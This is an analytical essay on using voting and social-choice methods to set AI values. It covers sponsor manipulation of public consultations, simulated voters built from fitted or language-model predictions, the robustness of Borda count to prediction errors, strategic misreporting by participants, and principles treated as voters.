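The sponsor of a vote has easier ways to get a particular result than packing a committee. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of Seth Baum's analysis, identifies three targets for manipulation: who counts as a member of society, how the organisers measure each person's values, and how they combine those values. Designers can exclude a group, ask loaded questions or count some people's values more than others'. Outsiders can pressure the designers or feed the system misleading data.

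The sponsor of each real exercise made choices of these kinds. Anthropic's screening excluded people who hadn't been following AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English. OpenAI chose the prompts, and Facebook wrote both of its options. The number of ideas in Anthropic's old constitution determined how many the public constitution could have. Nothing shows that either AI company made these choices to get a particular answer, and most of the choices have a plausible practical reason. But a sponsor who wanted a particular answer could have made the same choices and given the same reasons.

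Baum doesn't regard all manipulation as bad. Campaigners for women's suffrage deliberately changed who could vote, and they were right to. A sponsor who recruits extra members of a small minority also deliberately changes the result. Separating good interventions from bad ones therefore requires an ethical argument, which a voting rule can't provide.

### Are these exercises democratic?

One argument for calling these methods democratic is that the alternative is less open. According to Lawfare, the values of leading AI systems otherwise depend on a handful of employees and opaque internal processes. In the 2023 exercise, 1,002 people from outside the company could vote on equal terms and propose their own principles. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about values can still accept the result of a fair procedure. Random selection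 also has a respectable history in juries, which are not elected.

One objection to these exercises is that participants had no power to make the companies do anything. Beltoft and colleagues use a scale that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, which runs from participation staged to justify decisions already made, through consultation with no obligation to act, to real control. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises belong in the middle. Facebook promised control but set a condition that users never came close to meeting. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers had already called its first vote "democracy theatre". Beltoft and colleagues worry about similar "participation washing", in which a developer collects the public's views, ignores them and takes credit for asking.

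A company has reasons to keep the final decision. Participants who ranked individual responses for OpenAI did not have to consider what would happen if a million people made the same request, and the company remains responsible for the harm its model does. A thousand panel members are also not accountable to the people they represent. These are good arguments for consultation, but they don't make it democratic, and "consultation" seems the more accurate word for what both AI companies did.

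Sponsors can still make a consultation harder to ignore. They can announce the rule before anyone votes and give a public reason for each proposal they reject. They can also publish the ballots, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in anonymised form. Anyone who doubts Anthropic's cutoff can apply a different rule to the Polis votes and see which statements would have made the list.

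## Simulated voters and principles that vote

A panel can vote once on a constitution, but it can't vote on every answer a chatbot gives. Virtual democracy uses predicted votes instead. The organisers ask each person to judge some example cases, then use that person's answers to fit a model that predicts how they would rank the options in a new case. When a new case comes up, each person's model predicts a ranking, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a decision.

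Conitzer and colleagues sketch a chatbot in which the language model writes several responses to a user's prompt, simulated voters rate them, and the user sees the winner. The developer could also hold these votes ahead of time and train the model on the results. To simulate the voters, a developer could draw up sets of personal characteristics that together match the population and have a single model predict how someone with each set would rate a response, so the voters need not copy particular people.

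### Two early systems

The best-known data come from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people to fit a model of each person's choices, with weights on 23 features such as the number of people at risk and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A car could not run 1.3 million models in time to act, so they averaged the weights into one model in advance. On 3,000 test cases, the averaged model chose the same option as a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

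By these figures, averaging changed few decisions, but they don't measure how well the individual models matched the people. Noothigattu and colleagues could not test this because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on new cases. The models may not have matched well, since each person gave only about 14 answers, fewer than the number of weights in each model. In a simulation with 20 features, the group decision was right 74.6% of the time with 30 answers per person and 88.2% of the time with 100.

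Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules all choose the same option when applied to a single averaged model. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because it comes from the averaged model, which represents the public as random variations on one opinion and can't produce a majority cycle like the one among the 23 citizens.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, kept the individual models separate. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisation receives each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each made roughly 100 comparisons between possible recipients, described by seven features such as distance and the time since the last donation. The fitted models predicted such comparisons with about 90% accuracy. For each donation,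 the models ranked hundreds of organisations, a Borda count combined the rankings, and staff received the recommendations with explanations. On past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without being less efficient.

This is good evidence that virtual democracy can work when voters know the problem well and a few features describe the options. Chatbot responses differ in many more than seven ways, so a hundred comparisons would be much less useful for predicting how someone would judge the next one.

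### Predicting votes with language models

A language model can predict a vote from a description of a person, without fitting a new model to that person's answers. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to predict people's ratings in their abortion study. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, summarise two tests of how well language models imitate voters. In the first, Yang and colleagues compared models with 180 human voters. The models' choices changed with the order of the options and even with the ID number given to each simulated voter, and GPT-4 relied too heavily on demographic stereotypes. In the second, Gudiño Rosero and colleagues used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election and found that language models predicted individual votes better than a weak baseline, a simple rule that assigned people the proposals of the candidate closest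 to their politics.

Newer models may well do better than GPT-4, but higher average accuracy would not rule out errors that favour one side. Suppose 100 citizens choose between direct medical answers and referrals. Referrals appeal to 30 of the 40 older citizens and 24 of the 60 younger ones, so they should win by 54 to 46. A model that goes by age alone predicts that all the older citizens want referrals and all the younger ones want direct answers. It is right about 66 people and wrong about the 34 who disagree with most of their age group. In its simulated vote, direct answers win by 60 to 40.

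A larger electorate with the same proportions would get the same wrong result. If the model instead had a 34% chance of being wrong about each person independently, referrals would still lead by about 51% to 49% on average, and in a large electorate they would almost certainly win. Developers therefore need to know how errors differ between groups as well as the overall error rate.

### Which rule tolerates wrong predictions?

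Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted ballots as on people's true preferences. They assume that each predicted ranking varies at random around the person's true ranking, and that each pair of options it reverses multiplies its probability by a number φ below one. Errors therefore reverse neighbouring options much more often than distant ones.

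They prove that Borda is robust to such errors. If one option's average Borda score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that the predicted ballots reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. Rules that follow the majority's ranking whenever there is no cycle, including ranked pairs and Copeland, have no such guarantee, even when the true margins are large.

Suppose 12,000 citizens rank the drafts ABC and 11,000 rank them BCA, so a majority prefers A to B. With φ at 1/9, the predictions swap neighbouring drafts 10% of the time but a first and third choice only 2.1% of the time, so A can lose its majority in the predicted votes.

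| | True preferences | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12,000 to 11,000 | 11,030 to 11,970 |
| A against C | 12,000 to 11,000 | 12,849 to 10,151 |
| B against C | 23,000 to 0 | 20,700 to 2,300 |
| Borda points for A, B and C | 24,000, 34,000 and 11,000 | 23,879, 32,670 and 12,451 |

Everyone who prefers A to B ranks the two next to each other, where the model often gets the order wrong, while those who prefer B to A rank C in between, so the model seldom gets their order wrong. A should win under any rule that follows majorities, but B wins when the predicted rankings are counted, and adding more citizens makes this mistake more certain. Borda elects B with both the true and the predicted rankings.

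That doesn't make B the right choice. A majority ranks A first, so Borda reliably gives the wrong result for a developer who thinks majorities should prevail. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the Borda winner. Burying is one of the main objections to Borda, but it is less of a problem here because simulated voters don't rank a rival lower to beat it.

Borda also looks better on welfare than it did. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that Borda's distortion is at most η(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η), where η again measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in utility. This bound is twice the one for maximal lotteries, and at η = 10 it lowers the upper limit on Borda's distortion from 25 to about 10. The result covers randomness in people's own choices but not errors in predicting those choices.

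Kahng and colleagues' guarantee holds only when there are many voters and a clear lead. On the original 23 ballots, C leads B by one Borda point, and prediction errors of the size in the table would typically shift that gap by about three points in either direction. The guarantee also assumes that the model's errors about different people are independent. If the model stereotypes a whole age group, its errors add up, and Borda can fail too.

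### Misleading one's own model

A simulated voter ranks options by its fitted weights, whatever the other voters do. But the person it copies supplies the data for those weights and can lie when supplying it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies such lying when the weights are averaged, the method Noothigattu and colleagues used.

Suppose 60 citizens care only about detail and 40 only about warmth. Each group reports two weights whose squares add up to one, and the system ranks responses using the average weights. If differences between responses point in all directions equally often, the groups disagree on which response is better in half of all pairs.

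| Reports (detail, warmth) | The 60 | The 40 | Average | Disputes the 40 win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 37% |
| Only the 40 exaggerate | 1, 0 | −0.67, 0.75 | 0.33, 0.30 | 46% |
| Each group's report is its best reply to the other's | 0.75, −0.67 | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0 | 0% |

Even with honest reports, the minority wins slightly less than its share of disputes. It would win only about 25% of them if the two groups' weights were 150° apart instead of 90°. In the last row, the majority pretends to dislike warmth just enough to cancel the minority's weight on it. Neither group can then gain by changing its report.

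Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever a stable pair of reports exists, meaning one that neither group has a reason to change. For a 60/40 split, no stable pair exists if the groups' weights are about 138° or more apart, so each group would keep finding reasons to change its report. Members of a group need to know only the groups' sizes and the direction of the average to do this, and they don't have to conspire. Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to lie, but the minority here would lose every dispute even if everyone were honest, whereas random dictatorship would give it 40% of them.

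Lying to a model is harder than lying on one ballot, because the person has to answer dozens of comparisons as if they held different values. It is also riskier, because the model applies those false preferences in every later case. If a BCA citizen always ranks C last to help B, their model will also vote for A, their least favorite outcome, over C when B isn't available.

### Can a weak option lose support when nobody sees a poll?

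Under plurality, C's supporters desert it because they learn that it is trailing. A model fitted to honest comparisons has no information about standings, so it keeps ranking C first whenever the person it copies would. Weak options keep their support, but voters lose a way to coordinate. The moderates in Duverger's example could unite behind one candidate after a poll, but simulated moderates would keep splitting their votes and let the radical win. This makes plurality a particularly poor rule for simulated voters. Using full rankings instead adds little burden, because the models can supply them without extra effort from people.

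Desertion can still enter through the training data. If the developer fits the models to votes from a plurality election, a citizen who ranks the options C, A, B but voted for A will have a model that prefers A to C and backs A even when C could win. The developer can avoid this by collecting comparisons without showing any totals.

A language model's training data may also include reports of the polls. If a developer asks the model how a CAB citizen will vote, the correct prediction may be A, because the citizen expects C to lose. The developer should instead ask which draft the citizen likes best. Even then, the order effects that Yang and colleagues found could concentrate votes on an option for reasons unrelated to its content. If every simulated voter slightly favours the first option listed, that option gains support from all groups at once, so the developer should vary the order from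 voter to voter.

### Principles as voters

Conitzer and colleagues point out that voters could represent ethical principles instead of people, with each principle ranking a chatbot's responses. Philosophers of science have similarly treated theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, as voters that rank theories. A model would judge how well each response satisfies each principle, and a voting rule would combine the judgements.

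Giving every principle one vote makes the result depend on how the drafters divided the text. Suppose helpfulness and honesty favour stating a drug dose, while harmlessness favours a referral. Stating the dose wins two to one. If the drafters split harmlessness into physical, psychological and financial harm, and all three favour the referral, the referral wins three to two. Citizens get equal votes because each has an equal claim to be heard, but principles have no such claim. Anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots, is also hard to justify here, because it would make a principle about tone count as much as a ban on helping with bomb-making.

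So the principles need weights, which the developer could set or the public could vote on. Conitzer and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which people rank responses and justify their rankings by how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed menu. The system learns to score responses on each principle separately and to combine the scores. Combining the scores brings back the original disagreement. If 60 people care more about helpfulness and 40 more about harmlessness, the system still needs one set of weights, and averaging people's preferred weights would create the incentives that Feffer and colleagues describe.

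Learning how to combine the scores is also risky. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained neural networks to imitate voting rules and found that even highly accurate networks often violated anonymity. In an earlier experiment they cite, a network trained on plurality results with three options and seven voters matched Borda 95% of the time and plurality only 86%. An explicit formula with published weights would let outsiders see how much each principle counts.

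When principles vote, the principles themselves can't vote strategically, but people can manipulate the result by choosing which principles to include and how to word them. Splitting one principle into three has much the same effect as letting one person vote from three accounts. The developer also writes the instructions for judging responses, and so influences which responses count as more harmless. Errors matter more too, because a single wrong judgement can change the result when there are only three voters.

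Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using ethical or legal principles where they give a clear answer and simulated voters for the remaining cases. This seems better than letting all the principles vote, because it prevents several minor considerations from outvoting a firm limit. People still have to decide which principles come first.

### Does a predicted vote have the authority of a real one?

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine experiment, as saying that its original purpose was purely descriptive. People who answered its questions were not voting on how cars should behave, but some of the same researchers then proposed using the data to automate decisions. A visitor who answered quickly out of curiosity might have answered differently, or refused, if the answers were to govern real cars.

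The participants in Lee and colleagues' project knew what their models were for and felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, so taking part was closer to giving someone instructions for a proxy vote. However, Lee and colleagues note that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs people express.

Even with consent, a prediction is only evidence of how someone would vote. A perfectly accurate opinion poll doesn't elect anyone, because an election gets its authority partly from people's act of choosing. Before voting, people can hear each other's arguments and change their minds, or decide to abstain, while a model fitted last year reproduces last year's opinions. Feffer and colleagues argue that better aggregation isn't enough, and that people with conflicting values may need ways to debate and reconcile them.

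But nobody could hold a real vote on every food donation or chatbot response. Without a predicted vote, a dispatcher or developer would usually decide, and their judgement may reflect the views of the people affected even less. Some of those people, such as small children, couldn't vote in any case.

Predicted votes therefore seem acceptable for frequent, minor decisions within limits that people have actually voted on, but not for adopting the limits themselves. People should be able to inspect, correct and withdraw their models. The developer should also put a random sample of cases to the real people and publish how often each group's models were wrong, which would expose errors like the age stereotype. These safeguards don't fully work for simulated voters built from lists of characteristics, because no particular person can correct or withdraw such a voter.
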